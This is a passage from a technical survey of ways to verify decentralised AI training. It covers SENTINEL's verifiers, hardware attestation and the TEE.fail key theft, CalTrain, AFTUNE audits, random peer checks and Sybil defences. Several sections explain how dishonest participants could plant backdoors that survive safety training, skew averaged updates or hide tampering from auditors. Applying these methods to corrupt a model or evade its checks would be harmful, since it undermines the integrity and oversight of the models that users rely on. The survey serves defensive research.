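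Dolatabadi and colleagues aimed to prevent disruption and left backdoors to future work. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, found that a worker running a single middle stage could implant a hidden behaviour in a 1-billion-parameter model while barely changing the validation loss. After subsequent safety training, the trigger still worked on more than 60 percent of unsafe requests. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any checks on the traffic between stages, so it is unknown whether SENTINEL would detect the attack.

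### The exchange between copies of a layer

A worker can pass all of SENTINEL's checks and still corrupt its stage. After the backward pass, the eight copies of a stage average the gradients for their weights, and this exchange doesn't pass through the verifiers. A worker could send correct activations to its neighbours and a false weight gradient to the other copies. If the copies take a plain average, that worker could control the whole stage's update in the way Blanchard and colleagues described.

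Robust averaging can be added here because the copies do send comparable updates. Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and still caught 81 percent of the attackers in a mixed test. The attackers in that test falsified only the traffic between stages, so the result shows that the two methods are compatible but not whether the combination stops attacks on the averaging.

The workers that compute the average can cheat too. In IOTA, two workers independently average each slice of the weights, and every possible pair of workers shares one slice. A dishonest worker's results therefore differ from those of every honest partner, which makes it easy to identify. With 50 workers, ten of them dishonest, 45 of the 1,225 slices go to two dishonest workers, who could agree on a false result if they found each other. Quinque and colleagues make it harder for them to do so by telling workers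 only about their own slices. The check confirms that a worker averaged its inputs correctly, but a false update among those inputs would still enter the average.

Unreliable connections can also make corruption harder to detect. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a public run in which volunteers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer GPUs. Connections failed so often that some workers averaged with only a tenth of their peers, and the copies of a stage drifted apart. Such drift would make honest workers' outputs more varied, so an attacker could alter its own outputs more without standing out. The run checked only the workers' code, which Snewin calls a "weak form of verification", and checks on each stage were planned for later.

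### When the coordinator fails

The verifiers cost little because SENTINEL runs them on machines that SWARM, an existing system for training over the internet, already uses to carry all the traffic between stages. Dolatabadi and colleagues put the price of one of these machines, called trainers, at about 15 cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker with a GPU, so 32 trainers cost about 3 percent as much as 128 workers. The coordinator also has to supply some of the workers. In the team's example of a 40-stage model with 320 workers, it runs 40, enough for one complete copy of the model.

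The team tested this arrangement on 128 separate cloud machines with 32 trainers. Training broke down without the checks but continued normally with them. SENTINEL detected two thirds of the attackers in the broadest test and flagged no honest workers.

A verification mistake by one trainer can spread to the others. SWARM sends each batch to whichever worker is available, so an attacker that one trainer misses will soon handle batches from the rest. Its false numbers then enter all their running averages, and Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the trainers could eventually flag every honest worker in that stage. A banned worker has little basis for an appeal, because the ban rests on an unusual distance, which does not prove that a computation was wrong.

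Overload is a smaller concern for the checks themselves, since each trainer checks only its own batches and a coordinator can add more trainers. But the shared directory that machines use to find each other became a bottleneck in Pluralis's public run, and the engineers had to divide it by stage. SENTINEL's trainers use the same kind of directory to share records of violations and bans, so delays there could let a known attacker continue.

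The design does not protect workers from a dishonest coordinator. The coordinator sees every activation and gradient, decides whom to ban, and can change any value passed between stages. The workers could not tell, because SENTINEL is built to replace suspicious gradients without their noticing. To expose such tampering, they would need signed records of what each verifier received and sent, so someone else could recompute the step.

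## A central authority that admits participants and certifies training

SENTINEL's verifier nodes vouch for one fact only, that a worker's numbers look normal. A central authority can also vouch for who a participant is, for the hardware and software it runs, or for a finished run as a whole. Each kind of certificate leaves a different kind of damage possible. Take worker D from the four-worker example, whose honest update would be +1 and whose owner sends −7 instead:

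| What the authority certifies | Evidence it uses | What D's owner can still do |
|---|---|---|
| D's identity | Company papers and a public key | Send −7, signed with D's own key |
| D's hardware and software | A signed report from the chip | Feed harmful data to the approved program |
| That D's update passed a check | The numbers D sends | Send 0.8 at every step instead of 1 |
| That the finished run followed its declared procedure | Records, checkpoints and data | Plant harmful documents in the dataset before the run |

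### Identity and revocation

To certify an identity, the authority checks the applicant's papers and then signs a certificate, a short file containing the applicant's name, public key and an expiry date. Anyone who trusts the authority can use the public key in the certificate to check the applicant's signatures. In the example, D's −7 arrives with a valid signature and certificate, and the average still moves to −1.

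The certificate makes D's owner answerable, because the other members know which organisation sent −7. The authority can revoke D's certificate by adding it to a list that members check before accepting a message. Revocation only stops later messages, so the members have to go back to an earlier checkpoint to remove the −7 already in the shared model. Anyone can make a new key for free, so preventing D's owner from returning under another name depends on how carefully the authority checks applicants' papers.

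In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware and considers identity checks on cloud customers feasible in the near term. The main weakness of these checks is poor coordination between cloud companies, because a customer that one company turns away can split the work among several others.

### The approved participants of INTELLECT-1 and Psyche

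*Covenant-72B* notes that INTELLECT-1 and Psyche, a training network from the company Nous Research, both limited participation to approved contributors. Prime Intellect invited anyone to contribute computing power to INTELLECT-1, but through its own platform, so the company controlled admission. In *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) thank companies such as Hugging Face alongside contributors listed only by online handles. Prime Intellect may know who these contributors are, but an outsider harmed by a fault in the model would struggle to sue someone known only by a handle.

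Thirty providers contributed, with at most 14 machines of eight GPUs each training at once. The machines were connected through a private network and averaged their pseudo-gradients after every 100 local steps, or about every 38 minutes. Each machine sent a signal every two seconds, and the system removed any machine that stayed silent for six seconds. This catches crashes but not bad updates from a machine that keeps signalling, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe no check on the content of updates.

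The software's compression did not protect the average from a scaled-up update. It cut off values more than six standard deviations from the update's mean, but it calculated the mean and standard deviation from that same update. If 13 machines send +1, the fourteenth can turn the average into −1 by multiplying its own update by −27. This also multiplies the update's standard deviation by 27, so the compression cuts off no more values than before. Krum or a median would have been hard to add to this design, because such filters have to compare the 14 separate updates and no machine held them all. The machines formed a ring in which each added its numbers to a running sum and passed it on.

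Psyche keeps its list of participants on a public blockchain, in a program called the coordinator, which also draws the random numbers that assign data to machines. Each machine identifies itself with a key it generates. The key shows that two messages have the same sender, but not who the sender is, so someone has to decide which keys to admit. According to Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company would screen providers centrally for the test network and open participation later.

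The screening compensates for the lack of a proven way to check participants' work. Some of Psyche's machines act as witnesses and confirm that the others have delivered results. It is harder to verify that those results are correct, and Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* calls a practical method "still an open problem". The company's approach is to give two machines the same data and measure how much their results differ. Even machines run by honest participants differ slightly, because of rounding and because their copies of the model are not quite identical. A strict limit on the difference would therefore flag honest participants, while a loose one would let an attacker alter the model slightly at every step.

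### From a chip's key to a signed report

Hardware attestation lets an authority check what software D's machine runs by relying on a signature from the chip instead of the owner's word. The owner's word isn't enough because, as the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* points out, an owner who might tamper with the work might also lie about using protected hardware.

The protected hardware is called a trusted execution environment. It keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine, including the owner's operating system. Server processors from Intel and AMD offer this, and so do recent NVIDIA GPUs. Checking a machine takes roughly five steps:

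1. In the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, a built-in component of the GPU verifies the firmware before the operating system can communicate with the GPU, as Red Hat (2026) explains. The main processor hashes the software it loads into the protected area.
3. The authority sends a random number, so that D's owner can't reply with an old report.
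4. The chip signs a report containing the hashes and the random number.
5. The authority traces the signatures back to the manufacturer's own key, checks that no certificate in the chain has been revoked, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

A worker with a GPU needs one report for the main processor and another for the GPU. Intel runs a service that checks both reports together for NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs and issues a signed result (Intel, 2026).

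If everything matches, D's machine is running the agreed training program, which would not replace +1 with −7. But a genuine GPU with a worn-out multiplier also passes, because the report covers the chip's identity and software but not its arithmetic.

The slowdown depends mainly on how much the chips communicate. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested data parallelism on four protected GPUs. On average, a training step took eight times as long as without protection, and almost 42 times as long for the worst model, because the GPUs had to encrypt and check every message they exchanged. NVIDIA's later Blackwell GPUs encrypt this traffic in dedicated circuits, and the company says these GPUs run at nearly full speed.

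The chain fails if someone steals a chip's signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For less than $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard and records the encrypted traffic. Because the encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext, they were able to work out the signing keys of fully updated Intel machines from the repetitions. They could then produce valid reports for unprotected machines, and they used such reports to pass off unprotected work on NVIDIA GPUs as protected. A few weeks earlier, a team led by KU Leuven had broken Intel's and AMD's memory protection with a $50 device called Battering RAM.

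Intel and AMD reply that their protection isn't meant to withstand attackers with physical access. That limit is reasonable in a guarded data centre, but in a run on volunteers' machines, every participant has physical access to the hardware that is supposed to stop them from cheating. Some attacks don't require physical access. StackWarp, which the German research centre CISPA disclosed in January 2026, lets a server's administrator interfere with programs inside AMD's protected area using only software. AMD has issued a fix, so an authority also has to check that each machine has installed it.

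### CalTrain: tracing bad data to its source

Protected hardware can also let an authority train on data it isn't allowed to see. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for fields such as health care and finance, where the law may forbid sharing raw data. Each participant encrypts its training examples and sends them to one server. The participants check the server's protected area by attestation and then send their decryption keys to that area. The protected area discards any data that does not match a registered participant's key, which keeps outsiders from adding examples.

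A registered participant can still send poison, and the encryption hides it from everyone else. CalTrain therefore keeps four items for every training example:

(*F*, *Y*, *S*, *H*)

*F* is a fingerprint, the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for the example. *Y* is the label, *S* the participant who supplied the example and *H* its hash. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system computes the fingerprint of the input that caused it and finds the training examples with the same label whose fingerprints are closest, as measured by ‖*F*(input) − *F*‖. The participants who supplied those examples are then asked for the originals, and the hashes show whether these are the same data they used for training.

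Gu and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model with a backdoor. When a photo contained the trigger, the model identified the person as one particular actor. For one such photo, all nine of the nearest training images were poisoned. For another, three of the nine were ordinary pictures with the wrong label, so the method exposed accidental errors as well as the attack. This led the team to inspect the 1,000 training images listed under the actor's name. Only 49.7 percent showed him, 24.3 percent were clearly mislabelled, and the links to the rest no longer worked.

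Tracing can only start once someone has noticed a wrong answer, and a backdoor may stay unused for years. It also narrows the search by label, which suits a classifier but not a language model trained on plain text. It depends on participants agreeing to hand over suspicious examples, and Gu and colleagues tested only one attack.

The protected area had only 128 megabytes of memory, so CalTrain kept the first layers of the network inside and ran the rest outside. In a test with an 18-layer image classifier, this slowed training by 6 to 22 percent, depending on how many layers were inside. The split hides the training data, but it doesn't protect the layers outside from the server's operator, who could alter their weights or the gradients they send back. The prototype skipped the attestation step because of Intel's licensing rules, so the experiments do not test it.

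### Berghoff's signed training procedure

A certificate for a whole run requires a record of everything that determined its result. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, proposes storing this record in a Merkle tree. The record includes the network's layout, the loss function, the optimizer and its settings, the random seeds, a hash of every training example, the order in which they were used, and the initial weights. The developer signs the root of the tree. An auditor who has the data can then repeat the run and check that it ends with the same weights, if the software is deterministic.

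Repeating a whole run is usually too expensive, and it would reveal all the data. In a second version, the developer also records checkpoints, and the auditor picks some of the segments between them to repeat. The developer has to hand over only the data for those segments. If *a* of *m* segments are false and the auditor checks *v* at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is about

*p* ≈ (1 − *a*/*m*)^*v*

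If five of a run's 2,500 segments are false, an auditor who checks 50 segments has a 90 percent chance of missing all five. To lower that chance to 5 percent, the auditor would have to repeat about 45 percent of the run.

An attacker can do a lot of damage within one segment. Berghoff notes that a developer could declare a normal number of steps for a segment but run many more, on large amounts of poisoned data. Repeating that segment would expose the false declaration, but an auditor who checks 50 of 2,500 segments has only a 2 percent chance of choosing it. Berghoff suggests favouring segments in which the weights change by an unusually large amount. The attacker can respond by falsifying the neighbouring checkpoints to even out the change, though this creates more false segments for the auditor to find.

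Berghoff estimates that each checkpoint of a network with about 134 million parameters takes up to 2 gigabytes, including the optimizer's state. At the same rate per parameter, 2,500 checkpoints of a 10-billion-parameter model would take about 400 terabytes. Berghoff stresses that the scheme doesn't detect poisoned data, which requires a separate check.

### AFTUNE: auditing a model the customer may not see

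Companies often pay a provider to fine-tune a model whose weights the provider keeps secret, so the customer can't repeat any of the training. The protected memory of one machine is also usually too small to hold the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for this case that trains on ordinary GPUs and uses protected hardware only for the audit.

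AFTUNE divides a run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few training steps. During training, the provider stores the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check. A protected processor at the provider's site loads each chosen block, compares the stored numbers with the hashes, repeats the computation and reports only whether the results agree. The outputs of one block are the inputs of the next, so a provider can't falsify one block's results without creating a mismatch somewhere. Measured on 2,048 training examples, the costs were:

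| Model | Block size | Training slowdown | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers × 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers × 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |

This adds far less overhead than training entirely inside a protected processor, which took 31 times as long as normal even for a small image model. Storage would become a burden in longer runs. If storage grows in proportion to the data, 100,000 examples would need about 9 terabytes for the larger model, even with large blocks.

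An audit is more likely to succeed when the provider has to falsify more blocks. According to Jin and colleagues, a customer who checks 5 percent of the blocks has a 99 percent chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. If the provider instead changes a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half of all blocks gives only a 50 percent chance, because the change may affect just one block. Adding a backdoor by editing a few neurons is an attack of this second kind. To catch a provider that replaces some of the customer's data, the customer can concentrate on the blocks that read the data. When a provider replaced 10 percent of the examples, this raised the chance of detection from 36 to 98 percent while halving the share of blocks checked.

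The recomputation runs on different hardware, so AFTUNE has to accept small rounding differences, and an attacker could try to hide changes among them. Jin and colleagues found that the backdoors they tested needed weight changes orders of magnitude larger than rounding error. This result doesn't rule out an attack made of many tiny changes that push in the same direction, like those that get past update filters. They also found the common bfloat16 format too imprecise for checking a finished model's answers, and recommend 32-bit numbers instead.

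Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on the protected hardware itself, which is a large gap after TEE.fail. The provider owns the auditing machine and has physical access to it. If the provider extracted the machine's signing key, it could run a fake auditor that approves every block. A customer could guard against this by having a third party host the machine, but the provider would have to agree to send its secret weights there.

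### What members gain and give up

Relying on one authority saves work. If 100 participants each inspected the other 99, they would carry out 9,900 inspections, but an authority needs only 100. Responsibility is also clear, because when an update turns out to be false, the members know who sent it and who admitted the sender. The authority can then exclude the sender within minutes, without a vote. These are strong reasons for a group of hospitals that already have contracts with each other to choose a central design.

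The same organisation can exclude someone for a bad reason, such as competition or political pressure, and the excluded party loses access just as quickly. *Covenant-72B* objects to approved lists because they keep training from being open to everyone. An authority that inspects updates or data may learn private information, and CalTrain avoids this only by relying on Intel's hardware instead.

Attestation gives the chip's manufacturer similar power. The manufacturer chooses which chips to certify and can revoke their certificates, so a company or government that controls the manufacturer's key could exclude an entire country's machines. Ansari discusses proposals for an additional "guarantee processor" that would supervise everything an AI chip sends and receives. One sealed processor is easier to protect than thousands of small circuits, but all the supervision then depends on it. Ansari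 argues that such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as seals do in nuclear inspections, because making it impossible is unrealistic.

Members can rely less on one organisation by splitting its signing key among several, so that, for instance, three of five have to approve each certificate. This protects against one dishonest or hacked organisation, but it slows urgent exclusions.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

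The web has relied on certification authorities for decades. When a browser opens a bank's website, it checks a certificate that links the bank's name to a public key. Browsers trust many authorities, and for a long time any of them could certify any website without the owner knowing.

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone with that certificate could pose as Google and read users' e-mail. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the breach, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not disclose it. It became public at the end of August because Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of Google's real keys, displayed a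 warning that a user in Iran reported.

DigiNotar could not revoke every false certificate because its records were incomplete. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting the company altogether, which also affected its honest customers, including the Dutch government. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by a week so that officials could replace their certificates. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. Similarly, if someone stole a training authority's key, members could no longer tell real participants from false ones, and they would have to stop the run until a new authority had readmitted everyone.

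Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper specified in 2013. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees. A log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a set time, usually a day, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without such promises. Anyone can request a short proof that a log contains a certificate, or that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. A dishonest log operator could still show different versions to different people, so observers need to compare the tree roots they receive.

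The logs don't prevent false certificates, but they make them visible. In 2015, Google found an unauthorised certificate for its own domain that Symantec, then a major authority, had issued. But the logs help only if someone checks them. Starting in February 2024, a Croatian authority, Fina, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a public service. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025.

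A training authority could publish its admissions, exclusions and certificates in the same kind of log. A participant could then see whether anyone had registered a second machine under its name, and an excluded participant could prove when it was excluded. The log would be less useful for exposing false certificates about finished runs. Google can recognise a false certificate for its own website because it knows which ones it requested. Nobody is similarly placed to recognise a false statement that a run followed its declared procedure, so someone has to check it by obtaining the checkpoints and data and repeating part of the training.

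### Signed models

Public logs are already in use for finished models. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models, developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The developer can sign with Sigstore, a service that confirms the signer's identity, for example through an e-mail account, and issues a certificate valid for only a few minutes. The signature goes into a public log, so users can still verify it after the certificate expires. Developers therefore don't need to keep a long-lived key that someone could steal.

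A user who downloads the model can check that nobody has changed it since the developer signed it, but this check would not detect a backdoor that was already in the weights.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller at Intel, 2025) extends the record back into training. The system uses protected hardware to produce signed statements about the datasets, software and intermediate models at each stage, and stores them in a transparency log. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, a developer can find the models trained on it. But because the hardware signs the statements, an attacker who stole a chip's key could add false statements to the log that look valid.

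## Random checks among peers without a trusted server

Participants who don't want to depend on a central authority can check each other's work. Recomputing a small random sample of gradients takes little extra computation, but someone has to choose the sample. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning* (2019), a trusted master machine does this. It checks the workers at randomly chosen steps and almost certainly identifies any worker that keeps sending false gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues removed the master in their protocol, Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce, which lets peers compute, average and check gradients without trusting any particular peer.

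The protocol applies to data parallelism. It assumes that fewer than half the peers are malicious, that all peers know each other's public keys, and that everyone can read the whole training dataset.

### One training step

Each step has six parts:

1. Every peer computes a gradient on a batch determined by a public random seed, so it can't choose its own data.
2. It cuts the gradient into as many slices as there are peers and broadcasts a signed hash of each slice.
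3. It sends each slice to the peer responsible for averaging it. That peer checks the slices against their hashes, combines them with centered clipping, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.
4. The peers generate a shared random number.
5. They use this number to check the averaging.
6. They also use it to draw validators and the peers to be checked. A validator skips its own gradient for the next step and recomputes another peer's last one.

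Take the four workers from the earlier example, where A, B and C send +1, D sends −7, and the plain average is −1. Suppose C is responsible for a slice with a single weight. C repeats the clipping until the result *x* stops changing, which happens when the shortened differences cancel out:

Σ (*g*ᵢ − *x*) × min(1, *τ* / ‖*g*ᵢ − *x*‖) = 0

where *g*ᵢ is the slice from peer *i* and *τ* is the clipping limit. If *τ* is 0.6, the result is 0.8. The three honest updates are each 0.2 above it, and D's counts as only 0.6 below it, so the differences add up to zero.

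C could also cheat, for instance by announcing 0.5. The differences would then be 0.5 three times and −0.6 once, and they would add up to 0.9 instead of zero, exposing C. In a real slice, each difference is a list of perhaps millions of numbers, too long to send to everyone. Each peer therefore multiplies its list, number by number, by a random list that everyone generates from the shared random number, and broadcasts only the sum of the products. These sums must also add up to zero across the peers. C can't tailor a false result to pass this test, because C had to commit to the result before the random list existed.

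D could cover for C by broadcasting a false sum. C could detect this because it holds D's slice, but as an accomplice it would stay silent. A validator that recomputes D's gradient can still find the false sum, and the peers then ban both D and C.

No peer must be able to predict or influence the shared random number. Each peer picks a random string and broadcasts a commitment to it. Once all the commitments have been broadcast, the peers reveal their strings and combine them, so a single honest peer is enough to make the result random. A peer that foresees a result it doesn't want could refuse to reveal its string, but the others then ban it and start again.

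These checks add little network traffic. With 16 peers and a billion weights of 4 bytes each, every peer sends about 7.5 gigabytes of slices and results per step, as it would in ordinary training. The hashes of all the gradient slices add about 8 kilobytes in total. A model ten times as large would add the same amount, because the length of a hash doesn't depend on the size of the slice. The extra traffic grows with the square of the number of peers, so the hashes for 1,000 peers would take up 32 megabytes. If each of the 16 peers had to run Krum or a median itself, it would have to download the complete gradients of the other 15, which amount to 60 gigabytes per step.

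### Accusations and bans

When a validator accuses a peer, all the others recompute the disputed gradient and compare its hash with the one the accused peer broadcast. They ban the accused if the hashes differ and the accuser if they match. Attackers can therefore force everyone to stop and recompute only a limited number of times, because each false accusation gets one of them banned.

Some offences leave no public evidence. If D sends its slices to everyone except A, only A and D know. A can have D removed without proof, but has to leave as well. Attackers can use this rule against honest peers, but it doesn't increase their share of the group. If 7 of 16 peers are malicious and one of them removes an honest peer this way, 6 of the remaining 14 are malicious, and the malicious share falls from 43.8 to 42.9 percent. This assumes that honest peers always deliver on time. On unreliable home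 connections, an ordinary network failure could lead one honest peer to remove another, and both would have to leave.

Validators and the peers who judge an accusation need the accused peer's batch, so the data must be open to all participants. Hospitals with private records therefore can't use the protocol. But because the data is open, anyone can recompute a peer's gradient with the agreed labels, so the protocol treats a peer that trains on wrong labels as an offender. None of the checks detect poison in the agreed dataset itself.

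### How long an offender lasts

Suppose the peers draw *m* validators at each step, *n* peers take part, and a fraction *δ* of them are malicious. Malicious validators never report each other, so the chance that a false gradient leads to a ban is about

*p* = *m*(1 − *δ*) / *n*

and an offender sends 1/*p* false gradients on average before the others ban it.

| Peers | Malicious | Validators per step | Share of peers busy checking | False gradients per offender |
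|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 6% | 28 |
| 16 | 7 | 2 | 13% | 14 |
| 64 | 31 | 4 | 6% | 31 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1% | 111 |

An attacker who cheats only at every tenth step stays ten times as long but sends no more false gradients in total. An attacker who needs only one false gradient faces little risk, since that gradient has a 96 percent chance of going unpunished in the first row, and validators never go back to check older steps.

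Gorbunov and colleagues use this limit to prove that training can reach any desired accuracy despite the attackers. Leaving out constants, the number of steps until the gradient's typical length falls to *ε* is at most

*L*Δ₀/*ε*² + *L*Δ₀*σ*²/(*nε*⁴) + *n*²*δσ*²/(*mε*²)

Here Δ₀ is the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, *L* measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, and *σ*² is the noise in the gradients. The first two terms are present even without attackers, and the attackers add the third. Halving *ε* makes the middle term 16 times as large but the attackers' term only four times as large, so at high accuracy the attackers hardly slow training down. This is because they can shift the result only a limited number of times, by a limited amount each time, and high accuracy requires small training steps, which reduce the effect of each shift.

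The attackers' term is the smaller of the two once *ε*² is below *L*Δ₀*m*/(*n*³*δ*), so the accuracy required depends strongly on the number of peers. With ten times as many peers and validators and the same share of attackers, *ε*² has to be a hundred times smaller.

The proof covers runs in which at most about a tenth of the peers are malicious. It also applies to a slightly different method from the one in the experiments, with plain averages instead of clipping, because the right clipping limit depends on how many attackers are active, which honest peers don't know. In this version, if more than half the peers report that an average is too far from their own slice, everyone recomputes it. The experiments used clipping with a fixed limit, and almost half the peers in them were malicious.

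### Experiments with almost half the peers attacking

The first experiments trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on 16 peers. Seven of them behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. Banning all seven usually took no more than 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except one, in which the attackers cooperated to keep their changes within the normal spread of honest gradients. Recovering from that attack took two validators. Weaker clipping made the model more vulnerable to very large false gradients. Without recomputation, medians and centered clipping on a trusted server failed against most of the attacks.

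Without attackers, the protocol changed final accuracy by −0.6 to +0.1 percentage points, depending on clipping strength. When the attackers cheated only every tenth step, they stayed longer but did less damage at the peak, and one validator was enough.

The team then trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, again with seven attackers and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model returned to its earlier loss much faster than if training had restarted from scratch. Without attacks, the loss was at most 1.3 percent higher than in ordinary training. Clipping took less than 3 percent of each step's time, or less than 4 percent during an attack.

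In the largest test, 31 of 64 machines attacked and four validators checked them. In one attack, the attackers reversed the signs of their gradients, and the damage peaked after about 20 steps. The honest peers banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its normal curve after about 150. These times fit the formula for *p*. If each attacker's chance of a ban stayed at its starting value of 3.2 percent per step, catching the last of the 31 would take about 125 steps on average. The team ran each of the two attacks in this test only once.

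Gorbunov and colleagues did not test the language model against the most persistent attack from the image experiments, because the attackers would have had to exchange gradients an additional time at every step. They also measured only accuracy and loss, which may not reveal a backdoor. Training continues from the damaged weights after a ban, so a backdoor that an attacker implanted with its about 28 false gradients might remain.

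A later study involving one of the same researchers, *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023), applied random checks to training with two opposing goals. One part of the system adjusts the network to lower the loss, while another adjusts noise in the input to raise it. A central server chose the validators, and any mismatch removed both the validator and the peer it had checked, so nobody had to decide which was at fault. With 20 workers, four of them malicious, random checks gave the lowest error on handwritten digits, slightly lower than robust aggregation with momentum. This supports the basic idea, but the task was small and the method used a central server.

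### One party posing as many

A ban has little effect if the banned peer can rejoin under a new name. The basic protocol prevents this because its list of peers is fixed at the start and only shrinks, but an open run has to admit newcomers.

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is to tell newcomers apart without a central authority. Two strangers can prove directly that they are different only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, the attacker can pass as any number by using the same machine for one test after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help either, since enough false members can vouch for any number of others.

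Gorbunov and colleagues test newcomers on the training itself. A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else and publishes their hashes, but the other peers leave its gradients out of the average and don't let it serve as a validator. It becomes a full member after randomly drawn validators have approved *T* of its gradients. From then on, it must publish a correct hash at every step or be banned. There can be at most half as many newcomers as full members.

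This makes it unprofitable to split one machine between two names. If the machine computes honestly for one name in a fraction *q* of the steps and for the other in the rest, the expected number of names that pass is

*q*^*T* + (1 − *q*)^*T*

With *T* = 10 and an even split, this is 0.002, compared with 1 for a machine that works under a single name. The test continues after admission, so the attacker can't reuse the machine for the next name, which Douceur's puzzles would allow. This security requires honest newcomers to do work that the run discards. With 64 peers, four validators, a tenth of the peers malicious and *T* = 10, admission takes about 180 steps.

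Under this rule, a participant's influence depends on computing power, and whoever supplies more than half of it controls the run. Slightly less than half can be enough, because malicious validators can approve each other without doing the work and use the time saved to maintain more identities. Open runs are still so small that a big AI company could easily supply a majority of the computing power. A banned attacker can also return after another period of honest work, so the number of false gradients has no limit. The convergence proof therefore no longer applies, and Gorbunov and colleagues call the rule a heuristic.

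Some of the same researchers chose a simpler solution for a public run. *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) describes how volunteers helped train an image generator for two and a half months. To join, volunteers needed an account with the company Hugging Face, which authenticated them. The paper presents outlier-resistant aggregation as an alternative or addition to authentication.

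### Inexact arithmetic and larger models

Like ByteDance's replays, these hash comparisons work only if healthy machines get bit-identical results. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, without deterministic settings, two runs with the same starting model and random seed had different losses from the third step on. Under the rules of Gorbunov and colleagues, such a difference would get an honest peer banned. The peers judging an accusation might also disagree and end up with different lists of who is still in the run. The ALBERT-large experiments on 16 machines avoided part of this problem by using the same type of GPU throughout.

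Rounding the results before hashing them doesn't fully solve the problem. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* points out that two nearly equal values can round to different numbers. For example, 2.4999 rounds to 2, but 2.5001 rounds to 3. The validator could instead accept small differences, but that leaves an attacker some room. It also requires the validator to download the other peer's full result, because hashes don't show how close two results are.

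In IOTA, the pipeline system of Quinque and colleagues, validators recompute activations and allow small differences from the submitted ones. They compare the two by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Used alone, this measure would miss activations that are all ten times too large. *PoCQ* (2026) does not use recomputation, so random validators can check updates even when participants keep their data private. Each validator compares the length and direction of an update with those of the other updates it holds. This takes much less time than a training step but, unlike recomputation, cannot prove that an update is false.

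Larger models make it harder to take part. Every peer must hold the whole model and the optimizer's state in memory, which according to Quinque and colleagues requires a server with several GPUs, such as eight H100s. Splitting the model into stages lowers this requirement, but then the run also needs checks like SENTINEL's.

When peers exchange pseudo-gradients instead of gradients, each check takes longer because the validator has to repeat the local steps, and small rounding differences can grow as it does so. It also takes longer to ban an offender. In a run like INTELLECT-1, with 14 machines and an exchange every 38 minutes, catching a single offender with one validator per round would take about 15 rounds on average, or more than nine hours. Each false update in that time could contain the effect of 100 local steps.

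More recent open runs have assigned some of these tasks to particular machines again. In Agora, contributors send their weights to Pluralis's own machines, which do all the averaging. Avraham and colleagues chose this because a contributor who disconnected in the middle of averaging would leave its slice unfinished for everyone. *Covenant-72B* describes a run in which a validator scores updates by how much they lower the loss, without recomputing them.

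## Covenant-72B: open participation scored by a validator

Peers can check a gradient by recomputing it only if they agree exactly on how to compute it. The Covenant-72B run had no such agreement. The company Covenant AI started the run in September 2025, and anyone could take part without approval, as Templar Research explained in *Checkpoint One*. The finished model, which the company described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 registered participants contributed over the run, and Covenant AI expected each to have eight or more NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Participants could modify the training software, and the validator's scores determined whose updates the model used and how much cryptocurrency each participant earned.

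### One round

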